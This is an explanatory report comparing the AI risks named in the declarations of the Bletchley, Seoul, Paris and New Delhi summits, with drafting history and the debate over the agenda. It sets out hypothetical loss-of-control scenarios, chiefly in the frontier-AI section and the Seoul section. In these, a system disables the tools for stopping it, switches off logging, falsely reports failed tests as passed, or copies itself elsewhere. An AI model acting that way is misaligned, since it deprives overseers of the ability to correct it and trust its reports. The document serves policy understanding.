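# Which AI risks the Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi summits named, and why the list changed

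## The four summits and how to read their declarations

The AI summits are international meetings at which governments discuss artificial intelligence with the companies that develop it, researchers and civil society groups. The United Kingdom held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Meetings in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed, and Switzerland is to host the next one in Geneva in 2027. At each summit, governments endorsed a joint text about AI. They named several grave dangers of the most capable systems in the first text but none in the fourth.

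| Date | Place | Official name | Host | Main declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Park | AI Safety Summit | United Kingdom | The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit |
| 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul and online | AI Seoul Summit | South Korea; co-host United Kingdom | Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI (leaders); Seoul Ministerial Statement for advancing AI safety, innovation and inclusivity (ministers) |
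| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris | AI Action Summit | France; co-chair India | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet |
| 16–21 February 2026 | New Delhi | AI Impact Summit | India | AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi |

"Declarations" and "statements" are both non-binding texts that governments endorse together. Seoul produced one of each because the summit met at two levels. Leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed the Seoul Declaration and its annex on 21 May, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Ministers agreed the Ministerial Statement the next day. The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), in the copy from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications,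 lists 27 countries and the EU in its opening. The ministers' text has wider support and discusses particular dangers in more detail, so it is the better one to compare with the other summits' texts.

The formal title of the New Delhi text is *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026), but Indian officials and most journalists call it the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact. The formal title includes the dates 18 and 19 February, although the wider event, with its trade exhibition, ran from the 16th to the 21st.

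Summits also produce documents by other authors, such as company pledges, chairs' summaries and commissioned scientific reports. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025) counts two of these among the main achievements of the first two summits: the safety commitments that AI companies made in Seoul and the scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley. A risk missing from a declaration may well appear in one of these documents, which carry a different authority.

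### How a declaration comes about

A summit declaration creates no legal duty. Unlike a treaty, it is not ratified, and no court or penalty enforces it. EU officials classify these declarations as "non-binding instruments", a category that has had its own internal rules since 2017. They used this label for Paris in the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence for People* (2025), and for New Delhi in the agenda item that became the Austrian Parliament's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026). When governments "resolve" or "commit" to something in a declaration, they express a political intention. A government that later ignores it faces no sanction beyond possible complaints from its partners or its own voters.

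The host country has the most influence over what a summit declaration includes, because it sets the agenda, chooses whom to invite and drafts the text. Velasco and colleagues, thirty researchers and policy specialists led from Oxford, wrote a memo shortly before the Paris summit, after a workshop with people who had organised the earlier ones. They concluded that each summit's main focus had largely followed the host's own priorities. Guest lists varied too. The UK invited 28 participants to the first day at Bletchley, while France expected more than 90 countries. The memo also argued that the series should stay focused on the most advanced AI, but its description of the host's role does not depend on that preference. When two declarations differ, one obvious possible explanation is that different governments drafted them.

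Other governments then negotiate the wording. Most of this negotiation is not public, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, needs the member states' consent before it endorses anything on the Union's behalf, and the paperwork for that is public. The member states authorised the Commission to negotiate the Paris statement on 2 December 2024. The Commission brought drafts to a working party of national officials on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025, and the officials discussed them and sent written comments. On 4 February it submitted a final version, which the Council of the European Union described as revised in light of those comments. Every delegation voted in favour, and the vote closed on the evening of 6 February, four days before the summit opened, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025). The copy sent to delegations on 7 February, the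 Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), still had "XX" in place of the number of participating countries.

India's text followed a similar course. A draft already marked "revised" reached EU member states on 10 February 2026, with the letters A, B and C in place of the endorsing countries (Council of the European Union, *AI Impact Summit Declaration*, 2026). Many people expected the declaration on the Friday of the summit, but it came out late on Saturday, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Despite the delay, the final version from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) differs from the draft in almost nothing but spelling, grammar and the list of endorsers.

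In Paris and New Delhi, at least, officials rather than leaders settled the wording of the declarations days before the summits, and the main question still open was who would sign. The surviving drafts are late ones, which show that the bargaining was nearly over by a certain date, but not what the first draft contained or which government asked for a deletion.

The list of endorsers can grow after a summit ends, so reports written at different times can give different totals and both be correct. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration in October 2024, almost a year after the summit, according to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). For New Delhi, Fortune counted 88 countries and international organisations in the days after the meeting. The Indian foreign ministry's list has since reached 92 entries: 90 countries, the EU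 and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a United Nations agency.

The AI summits have no permanent office, unlike the United Nations climate conferences, which have a secretariat that existed before the first conference and organises each one. Velasco and colleagues proposed a small standing team as one of several reforms. Without one, a promise made at one summit carries over to the next only if the new host takes it up. This can work. In Seoul, companies promised to present their plans for managing risk in Paris, and the memo credits the regular timing of the meetings for such follow-through. Shared hosting also helped, since the UK hosted Bletchley and then co-hosted Seoul, and India co-chaired Paris before hosting New Delhi, but no government helped to run both Seoul and Paris.

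### Frontier AI, misuse and loss of control

Much of the summits' vocabulary comes from the UK, which hosted the first one. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for participants and the public, defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing, translating and programming, while a narrow system does one. The government's *Frontier AI* lists mainly large language models as examples from the time. These models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn from vast amounts of text to predict the next word. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, fell outside the definition because it cannot do a wide variety of tasks. In the Bletchley Declaration, governments also included narrow systems with harmful capabilities.

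The definition sets no fixed level of ability. A model that was at the frontier in November 2023 stops qualifying once better ones overtake it, so the term refers to much more capable systems in a 2026 text than in a 2023 one. Some writers, including Velasco and colleagues, use "advanced AI" in nearly the same sense.

Misuse is harm that a person causes on purpose with an AI system. The British examples were of a "bad actor" using AI to help carry out a biological attack or cyberattack, develop dangerous technologies, or interfere with critical systems. Loss of control is harm from an AI system that acts against human intent and escapes correction. In 2023, British officials described this less clearly, as risks from advanced systems "that we would seek to be aligned with our values and intentions". An "aligned" system pursues what people actually want from it. Diplomats prefer softer phrases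 for loss of control, such as "issues of control".

Misuse and loss of control differ in where the harmful aim comes from. A criminal who has a model write software to lock up a hospital's computers is misusing it. Control is lost if a company asks a system to keep a service running at all costs, and the system disables the tools engineers could use to stop it. Nobody wanted harm, but the people responsible can no longer correct the system. An ordinary fault is neither misuse nor loss of control. If a program recommends the wrong dose of a drug and staff notice, switch it off and repair it, they have had an accident but kept control. Some cases are both, such as when a person deliberately releases a system that nobody can stop.

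Governments need different measures for misuse and for systems whose own behaviour is dangerous. A company can reduce misuse by checking who its customers are or by refusing certain requests. Those measures do little about the second risk, which requires developers to test how a system acts and keep a reliable way to stop it.

### Sources of risk, risk domains and general values

A sentence in a declaration can refer to danger in several ways that are easy to confuse. Three invented sentences show the difference.

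- "People may use advanced AI systems to cause harm on purpose."
- "AI could endanger the computer networks on which hospitals depend."
- "AI should be safe, trustworthy and inclusive."

The first names a source of risk, in this case misuse, but not where the harm would occur, which could be a poisoned water supply or an emptied bank account. The sentence about hospitals names a risk domain, the field in which harm would occur, in this case cybersecurity. It doesn't specify the cause, which could be a criminal or a runaway system attacking the same network. Domains need not involve weapons or attacks. They also include the labour market and information integrity, the reliability of what the public reads and hears.

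The sentence about safe, trustworthy and inclusive AI expresses general values and names no danger. Ministers can sign it without compromising, whether they think AI might help someone start an epidemic or think it carries no serious risk. The word "safe" causes most of the confusion, because it sounds like a reference to particular hazards, but in a list of approving adjectives it refers to none. Counting how often "safety" appears in each declaration would therefore reveal little about which dangers governments had named.

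Any source of risk can arise in any domain, and a precise sentence includes one of each, such as misuse in biology or loss of control in cybersecurity. A government that signs a sentence about biological weapons knows which officials to call and which experiments to ask AI companies about, but it can cite almost any existing programme as its response to a vaguer sentence about trustworthy AI.

A field counts as a risk domain only where the declaration connects it with possible harm. A mention alone is not enough, because governments often write about AI in energy, science or employment in the hope of benefits there.

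### What a signature is evidence of

A declaration is good evidence of what many governments were willing to sign on a given date. The endorsers of the New Delhi text include the United States and China, Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel. If all of them accepted a sentence, probably none had a strong reason to refuse it. The presence of a specific danger in a widely endorsed text is therefore more informative than its absence, because any of the negotiating governments could have objected to including it. The evidence is still limited, because it is easy to sign a text that doesn't require anyone to act.

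A summit declaration is poor evidence of how likely or how grave governments think each danger is. The Bletchley signatories all endorsed one text, but the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) records that the minister responsible told Parliament a week later that they held "a range of views as to which risks should be prioritised". Diplomats write lists that everyone can accept, and the order of the items need not reflect anybody's estimate of the odds. A government's private beliefs are even harder to infer, because it may sign out of courtesy to the host or decline to sign because of a paragraph unrelated to risk.

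Omissions are the hardest part of a declaration to interpret. A risk may be missing because the host had other interests, a government objected, or the negotiators thought it belonged elsewhere. The UK government openly gave the last reason before Bletchley. It planned to concentrate on misuse and loss of control, and said that misinformation, discrimination and mass automation were better left to existing international bodies and national policy, though it did not mean to minimise them. The reason is clearer for military AI. A footnote limits the Paris statement to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits". The statement therefore omits autonomous weapons because they were outside the agreed scope of the talks, which doesn't suggest that the governments thought them harmless.

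## The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023

The British hosts announced the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023, the opening day of the summit, while the first talks were still under way. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed it, according to the list that the UK government keeps with the text:

- Africa: Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda
- Americas: Brazil, Canada, Chile and the United States
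- Asia and the Pacific: Australia, China, India, Indonesia, Japan, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea
- Europe: France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom
- Middle East: Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates

New Zealand became the twenty-ninth country to join the declaration on 23 October 2024, having already signed a text from the Seoul summit that May, according to *NZ Joins UK Initiative For AI Safety* by Collins, its technology minister. Totals differ between accounts partly because the organisers were inconsistent. The UK government's press release, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), includes the EU among the 28 in one line and lists it in addition to them in another.

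The declaration has ten paragraphs. The governments put the gravest dangers in the fourth, where the order of the clauses matters.

### The paragraph on frontier AI

The Bletchley Declaration says that "particular safety risks" arise at the frontier of AI, and also from narrow systems whose capabilities could cause harm. It names two sources of risk, "intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning loss of control. It says both arise partly because people do not fully understand the models' capabilities and so find them hard to predict.

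The risk domains appear only after this. The governments were "especially concerned by such risks in domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology". "Such risks" refers to misuse and issues of control, so the sentence covers both sources of risk in both domains. The words "domains such as" leave the list open. The governments named biotechnology as a field but did not mention chemistry or weapons of any kind.

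The same sentence ends with disinformation, which the governments described differently, as an existing risk that frontier AI may "amplify". People spread false stories long before language models existed, and the worry is that AI could increase their volume and quality.

The next sentence contains the declaration's most quoted words, on the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". "Deliberate" and "unintentional" roughly correspond to misuse and loss of control. The governments linked the potential harm to the models' "most significant capabilities" rather than to any domain. They gave no probability or date and did not use the words "extinction" or "existential" anywhere in the declaration. They called it "especially urgent" to better understand the risks and possible responses.

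Loss of control is therefore a source of risk in the declaration and does not belong in a list with the domains of cybersecurity and biotechnology. Summaries often blur this distinction. The British government's press release mentioned misuse and issues of control, but added disinformation to the two domains as a third cause of "particular concern". ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval* listed cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as the three key areas of risk and left out loss of control. The House of Lords Library quoted the sentence about misuse and control and read it as covering loss of control, which is closer to the text. Anyone who works from a three-item summary will wrongly conclude that governments first took up human control at a later summit.

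### Everyday harms and development

The third paragraph, which concerns AI in general, covers bias, privacy and fairness. In it, the governments accepted that AI poses "significant risks" in areas where people already encounter it, including housing, employment, education, health and justice. They listed matters that need attention, among them human rights, transparency, accountability, bias mitigation, data protection and "appropriate human oversight". Most of these are values rather than named dangers. Oversight here could mean, for instance, a caseworker checking an automated decision about benefits, which has little to do with a system that resists correction.

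The governments called all of these concerns "critically important" and affirmed the urgency of addressing them. In the same paragraph of the declaration, they noted that AI can generate deceptive content, so false material is the only danger they raised as both an everyday problem and a frontier one. But they limited their follow-up work to frontier risks. The agenda near the end of the declaration is to identify "AI safety risks of shared concern" and build policies in response to them, with no equivalent programme on bias or privacy.

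The Bletchley Declaration already covered development and inclusion, which later hosts made much more prominent. In its second paragraph, governments hoped to use AI for public services, food security, clean energy and the United Nations Sustainable Development Goals. In the sixth, they wrote of "bridging the digital divide" and welcomed policies that could help developing countries build their own AI capacity. No public record shows which governments asked for these lines. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) does report that participants spoke of countries that would feel AI's effects despite having little access to the technology needed to build it.

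The declaration recognised developing countries, but its verb was "welcome" and no government promised to pay for anything. Separately, the UK, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and other partners put £80 million into a programme on AI for development, which the minister's report to the UK Parliament described as working with institutions across Africa. What the declaration left open was perhaps more useful to developing countries' governments. Each country could classify risks according to its "national circumstances", and the endorsers agreed to work through existing international forums as well as future summits, so a government that distrusted British or American rules could sign without giving anything up.

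### How the wording softened

A leaked draft dated 16 October allows a rare comparison with the final declaration. Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*, reported that the UK had circulated the draft to attending governments and that officials hoped to settle the wording by 25 October, a week before the summit.

| Subject | Draft of 16 October | Text of 1 November |
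|---|---|---|
| Weight given to misuse and control | "The most significant of these risks arise from" them | "Substantial risks may arise from" them |
| What a control problem is | Systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| Where grave harm comes from | "most dangerous capabilities" | "most significant capabilities" |
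| Systems whose developers bear special responsibility | "unusually powerful and potentially dangerous" | "unusually powerful and potentially harmful" |

Most of the edits softened the wording. Governments signing the draft would have ranked misuse and loss of control above every other frontier risk. In the final text they said only that both could be substantial, though the word "catastrophic" remained.

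The change to the control clause also broadened its meaning. The UK government published a discussion paper, *Frontier AI*, in the last week of October, and its table of contents divides loss of control into two cases: people gradually handing decisions to systems whose aims do not match their own, and future systems actively reducing human control. A summary by the law firm Wiggin, *UK Department of Science, Innovation, Technology publishes papers on frontier AI*, gives medical software that misdiagnoses patients as an example of the first case. The leaked draft described only the second, in which a system seeks influence for itself. The final wording is milder and vague enough to include both, so a government that thought power-seeking machines were science fiction could still sign it.

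Nobody has published a record of who asked for the change, but the discussion paper offers a clue. It includes almost the same phrase about systems seeking influence. In the passage reproduced in *UK government publishes frontier AI capabilities and risks*, British officials attributed the idea to "some experts" and added that "this is contested". The UK would have found it hard to ask 27 other countries to jointly assert a claim that its own officials had called contested. The European Commission is an unlikely source of the objection. Milligan and Deutsch reported that it wanted the summit's approach to match the EU's own AI legislation, with attention to cyberattacks and to loss of control over advanced systems.

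### Why the British government wanted a text about severe dangers

For most of the decade before the summit, British AI policy focused on bias, opaque decisions and the labour market, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of the country's AI regulation (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025). A House of Lords committee concluded in 2018 that the real risks were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature" than superintelligent machines. In July 2022 ministers were still asking regulators to focus on high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical ones. After OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, the government began to doubt that its light-touch approach was enough.

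Public warnings followed in 2023. In the best known, a one-sentence statement, hundreds of AI experts said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, quoted it a week before the summit in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023). He said that nobody needed to lose sleep over the risk and that some experts thought it would never materialise. But he argued that political leaders had a duty to act, because the consequences would be very serious if it did and the biggest developers were themselves issuing warnings. He also listed nearer dangers, including chemical and biological weapons, terrorism, fraud and cyberattacks.

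Sunak promised to "push hard" for the first international statement on the nature of the risks. He also had national reasons, and said that leadership in safe AI would attract jobs and investment to Britain. The National's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit set to highlight risk of catastrophic harm* (2023) reported that he had told his cabinet the country was "uniquely placed" to lead because it was third in the world on AI, behind the United States and China. He insisted that the UK would not "rush to regulate". A joint statement about risks suited those aims because it brought international standing without requiring a new law at home.

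The wish to hold a British AI summit was older than the concern with severe dangers. Ritchie and colleagues note that the Lords committee of 2018 had already proposed a global summit in London on the ethical use of AI. They also point out that Britain lacks the United States' direct influence over AI companies, the EU's market power and China's economic weight. Bringing others together was one of the few roles available to it. The existing wish for a summit seems to have taken its subject from the warnings of 2023, though these came from people whom ministers had reason to take seriously.

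The discussion paper set out the government's case in more detail. A panel that included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Arvind Narayanan and Sara Hooker commented on it. The government said the paper did not represent official policy. Officials sorted the dangers into harms to society, misuse and loss of control. False content again appears twice, as misinformation under harms to society and as organised disinformation under misuse. The government published the paper with a report that drew on intelligence assessments, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*.

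In the introduction to *Frontier AI*, officials wrote that the "overarching risk" was a loss of trust in the technology, which would permanently deny people its benefits. This treats safety as a means to adoption. If people came to fear AI after a disaster, they would stop using it, and the promised gains in health and productivity would be lost. Ministers who argued this way could hold a summit about catastrophe and still call themselves optimists about AI, as Sunak did.

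### The United States and China

The American government supported the summit and made its own announcements about AI. President Joe Biden signed an executive order on 30 October that required AI companies to report risks their technology could pose. On the same day the G7, a group of large advanced economies, agreed on principles and a voluntary code for developers. At Bletchley the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced an American AI safety institute to go with the British one. The administration had therefore already accepted that the most capable models needed some official scrutiny, and the declaration did not ask for more than that.

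The US commitment to the event looked less certain. The Institute for Government (2023), a London research organisation, noted that Vice-President Kamala Harris confirmed her attendance only on 26 October. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre who was there on the first day, wrote in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that Harris did not dismiss existential risks entirely. But he said her speech left no doubt that Washington was focused on practical ways to reduce risk from a promising technology.

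Inviting China was the more difficult decision. The foreign secretary, James Cleverly, confirmed the invitation in September, a week after news broke that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for Beijing, which the researcher denied. Cleverly argued that Britain could not keep its public safe if it excluded a leading AI nation, according to HuffPost UK's *China invited to UK AI summit despite Commons spy row*. Members of the governing party objected, including the former prime minister Liz Truss, who wrote to Sunak that she was "deeply disturbed", as Forrest and Devlin (2023) reported in *Liz Truss 'deeply disturbed' by Sunak's invitation to China*. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) records that she wanted Britain to work with allies instead. Some in Europe also resented that the guest list included China but left out 21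 of the EU's 27 member states.

Ministers defended the choice on grounds of safety. Jonathan Berry, the minister for AI, told City A.M., in *UK minister*, that the world could not have one method of ensuring safety for China and another for everyone else. The subject probably helped too. A text on human rights or surveillance would have divided the participants at once, while terrorists with biological weapons and systems that nobody can correct threaten every government, whatever its politics.

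China sent Wu Zhaohui, its vice-minister of science and technology. He called for collaboration against the potential unintended harms of frontier AI, according to *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023). He also joined the closed meetings of government leaders on the second day, although nobody acknowledged this publicly at the time. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired one of the roundtables.

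China's endorsement is strong evidence that the wording on misuse and control was acceptable across a deep political divide. Countries found it harder to agree on who should inspect the models. On 2 November a number of them agreed with AI companies that governments would test new models before release, but Martin described these governments as a "western subset" of those that had endorsed the declaration.

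### What participants ranked as pressing

The summit's first day had eight roundtables, four on risks and four on what companies, governments, international bodies and scientists should do. The UK government discussed the points with each chair and soon afterwards published short summaries in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). The summaries are more candid than the declaration because nobody had to endorse them.

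The group on misuse, led by the Canadian minister François-Philippe Champagne, said that models of GPT-4's generation made it "slightly easier" for unskilled attackers to mount cyberattacks or design biological or chemical weapons, and that this danger would grow as models improved and spread. Participants were therefore already discussing chemical weapons, which the declaration did not mention.

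Yi Zeng's group discussed sudden leaps in capability. Its members expected future systems to keep surprising their creators, especially once people connected them to other systems. They worried in particular about openly released models, which no company can withdraw after someone discovers a dangerous ability. Leaps in capability make misuse and loss of control harder to prepare for, rather than being a separate way of causing harm. The declaration mentions them only in its remark that capabilities are hard to predict.

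Singapore's minister Josephine Teo chaired the discussion of loss of control. The participants thought the systems of 2023 were fairly easy to control because they needed human prompts, usually failed at long plans and had few ways to act in the world. They agreed that no current model posed an existential risk and that it was unclear whether anyone could ever build one that would substantially evade human oversight. But they found too little evidence to rule it out. Despite this uncertainty, they suggested that restrictions on some frontier development, or even a pause, might be suitable in the near term. The declaration does not include this suggestion. The chair's summary listed eight ambitious ideas for later summits, which include making companies prove a model safe before they release it, but not a pause.

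The Dutch technology-policy specialist Marietje Schaake chaired the fourth group, on effects on society. Its summary used the most alarming language about existing systems, describing the societal risks of known frontier AI as "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality".

British officials stated this judgement more weakly in their later accounts. In the chair's summary of 2 November, they reported "suggestions" that societal risks might pose an urgent threat to democracy, human rights and equality. The minister's report to the UK Parliament a week later left out the threat to democracy and, on societal risks, discussed only disinformation and the amplification of existing inequalities. Both documents rank misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability as "particularly pressing". Those were the subjects of the first three roundtables, and the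 hosts had chosen misuse and loss of control as the summit's focus in September. The ranking is better evidence of what the British government concluded from the meeting than of how the participants would have ranked the risks.

Both documents also acknowledge that participants disagreed about priorities. Martin saw three camps. Some, following the computer scientist Stuart Russell, feared that people were building something cleverer than themselves and might not survive it. Meta led the optimists and sent its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, and its head of global affairs, Nick Clegg. Martin counted himself in a middle group that saw separate, manageable problems, from biased public services to larger cyberattacks and easier access to biological weapons. The declaration accommodated all three camps by using the word "catastrophic" for the fearful, opening with paragraphs on opportunity for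 the optimists, and naming specific domains for security officials.

### The objection that the agenda was too narrow

Criticism of the summit's scope began within hours after the organisers published it in September. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* collected several complaints. Jack Stilgoe of University College London proposed other priorities, including election misinformation, deepfake abuse, labour rights and privacy. Some objected to the term "frontier AI", which the magazine traced to an OpenAI paper of July 2023. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body on AI and society, had argued that if the term always referred to the next model, existing models would be exempt from regulation.

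On 30 October more than 100 organisations and individuals sent Sunak an open letter. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) reproduces its main passages. The signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla and trade union federations from several continents. They objected to the agenda's focus on remote "existential risks" when people were already losing jobs or loans through automated decisions and police were using discredited prediction software. They also objected to the guest list, because companies that built the systems were helping to shape the rules while affected workers and communities had been excluded.

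The organisers said that existing international bodies and national policy would deal with the harms outside the summit's scope. This was reasonable at the international level, where the Council of Europe was negotiating a treaty on AI and human rights. It was weaker within the UK, where the government pointed to its white paper on AI regulation. Lilian Edwards, a professor of technology law at Newcastle University, replied that the white paper made no regulatory changes. The government also argued that the guest list had to be short for the discussion to be useful, and it held or supported 24 events beforehand to hear from others. It reported that participants in these events broadly accepted the frontier risks on the agenda but added bias, disinformation, fraud and the loss of jobs.

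The critics had some effect before the summit opened. By late October, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) was describing the summit's subject as "misuse, loss of control and societal harms", which was broader than the September description. The programme also included a separate roundtable on society. Rashik Parmar, the head of BCS, the British computing society, welcomed the declaration's attention to disinformation, which he considered more pressing than speculation about existential risk. The civil-society groups invited to the summit were still dissatisfied. In a statement reproduced in AI Now Institute's *AI Now joins civil society groups in statement calling for regulation*, they argued that existing evidence of harm already justified mandatory transparency and testing, and that a handful of invited groups could not represent everyone affected.

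The hosts maintained throughout that work on frontier risks and work on present harms were "not mutually exclusive". That is true, but officials have limited time and money. Martin, who supported the summit, compared the situation to the early years of internet security, when governments prepared for a "Cyber 9/11" that never came and paid less attention to the ordinary software flaws behind mass data theft. His point was about how much effort to spend on each danger. He did not claim that the comparison justified ignoring an unlikely disaster, and it would not. The declaration gives governments no guidance on how to divide their effort.

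## The Seoul Ministerial Statement of May 2024

At Bletchley, governments agreed that some AI risks could be catastrophic, but not on how to recognise a model that posed one. On the eve of the Seoul summit, a senior official in the South Korean president's office predicted "noticeable progress" in defining the risks and how to assess them, according to The Korea Times' *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity* (2024). The ministers who met in Seoul on 22 May 2024 were more specific, but about fewer dangers. They described chemical and biological weapons and the evasion of human oversight in some detail, but did not name cyberattacks or disinformation.

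### The leaders' text and the ministers' text

Leaders representing Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union met by video on 21 May and endorsed the Seoul Declaration. The UK government's copy, *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), mentions a "broad range of risks" but names no risk domain. Most of its nine paragraphs concern cooperation between governments, companies and international bodies. The leaders also called for the protection of democratic values and the rule of law, and in an annex they backed a network of AI safety institutes, the state bodies that test advanced models. Someone who read only this declaration would think that leaders had stopped naming severe dangers nine months before the Paris summit.

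The Ministerial Statement of the following day names the dangers. It was endorsed by 27 countries and the EU. Brazil, China and Ireland endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but not this statement, while Mexico and New Zealand are new. Ireland's absence matters less than Brazil's or China's because the EU endorsed the text as a body.

Nine of the 27 countries that endorsed the statement may have accepted its wording without debating it in Seoul. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists only 18 of the 27 among the main participants in the ministers' sessions. The other nine, including Indonesia, Italy, Kenya and Mexico, appear only as adopters of the statement. The Japanese list could be incomplete, since the British programme had announced representatives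 of 30 countries, but it matches the count of 21 delegations, with the EU and the United Nations, in The Asia Business Daily's *Promoting Low-Power AI Semiconductors"… 'Seoul Ministerial Statement' Adopted*. Officials had probably settled most of the wording in advance, as they later did for Paris and New Delhi.

### Chemical and biological weapons

The ministers used "severe risks" to mean the gravest dangers that frontier AI could pose without mitigation. They gave one example of misuse and one of loss of control.

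In paragraph 1.3, the Seoul Ministerial Statement recognised that a model could pose such risks if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" with chemical or biological weapons. The help could come at any stage from development to use, and could also concern the means of delivery. "Meaningfully" excludes a model that only repeats a school textbook. "Non-state actors" are people who do not act for a government, such as terrorists, criminal groups or individuals acting alone. The example does not cover a state that uses AI in its own weapons programme, although the treaties banning those weapons would still bind that state if it had joined them.

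This is much more definite than the Bletchley wording. The ministers in Seoul specified the weapon, the kind of person who might seek it and the kind of help AI might give, in enough detail that an official could turn the concern into an experiment. The Bletchley wording expressed concern about "biotechnology", a field in which most people do useful work, without saying what governments feared from it.

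The ministers also tied the danger to existing law by citing the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention and United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540. Since 2004, the resolution has required states to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state actors. It uses phrases such as "non-state actors" and "means of delivery", so diplomats could describe a new danger in terms their governments had used for twenty years, which probably made it easier to accept. The resolution also covers nuclear weapons, but the ministers left those out.

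The Seoul statement was the first of the summit declarations to name chemical weapons. Participants in the Bletchley roundtable on misuse had already discussed them, and Sunak had mentioned them together with biological weapons the week before that summit. The addition is less likely to have come from the scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise working on AI safety, told the ministers' session that the interim version covered the misuse of science only for biology and should add chemistry.

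### Loss of control, described by its mechanisms

At Bletchley, governments had written vaguely of "unintended issues of control". In paragraph 1.4 of the Seoul statement, ministers described how a system might escape control. They recognised that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", and listed several means:

- **Circumventing safeguards.** A system might switch off the software that records its actions.
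- **Manipulation and deception.** It might report that a failed test had succeeded, so that engineers do not look more closely.
- **Autonomous replication and adaptation.** It might copy itself to other computers and alter itself without a person's explicit approval. Engineers who shut down the original would then not have stopped it.

The illustrations are invented, but the headings follow the ministers' wording. The ministers also distinguish between a model's capabilities, which are things it can do, and its propensities, which are things it tends to do. For example, a locksmith has the capability to burgle most of the houses in a street, but usually has no propensity to do so.

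The Seoul examples return to the case in the leaked British draft of 2023, in which systems actively reduce human control. They omit the gradual handover of decisions, which the final Bletchley wording also covered. But the ministers avoided the claim contested in 2023, that AI systems would want influence. They said only that an ability or tendency to evade oversight could be dangerous, which a government can accept without believing that machines have desires.

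The ministers were also cautious about the evidence. They qualified both examples with "could" and "potential", and called for more data on models with "highly advanced agentic capabilities", meaning those that can carry out long tasks with little human help. But in the same sentence they acknowledged the "necessity" of preventing the misuse or misalignment of such models, without making prevention conditional on the research.

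### What happened to cyberattacks and disinformation

Governments had singled out cybersecurity and disinformation at Bletchley, but neither appears as a danger in the Ministerial Statement. Two of its terms could be mistaken for references to them. The "malicious adversarial attacks" in paragraph 1.2 are attempts to defeat a model's own safeguards, and the "deception" in paragraph 1.4 is a model deceiving the people who oversee it.

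The ministers did not declare these dangers unimportant, but they changed which risks they specified. Their section on safety opens by calling it imperative to guard against "the full spectrum of AI risks". It says weapons and evasion could pose severe risks, but does not call this list complete. Most of the ministers had also endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, and none withdrew from it.

Neither the co-hosts' accounts of the summit nor the reports by journalists, lawyers and policy institutes explain the omission. The programme may partly explain why disinformation was left out. The ministers met in two sessions, one on AI safety and one on "sustainability and resilience". The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists the mass production of misinformation and disinformation under the second session, with energy use, effects on the labour market and bias. The Japanese ministry's account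 confirms that participants discussed it there. The organisers had therefore separated disinformation from the gravest dangers before the ministers met.

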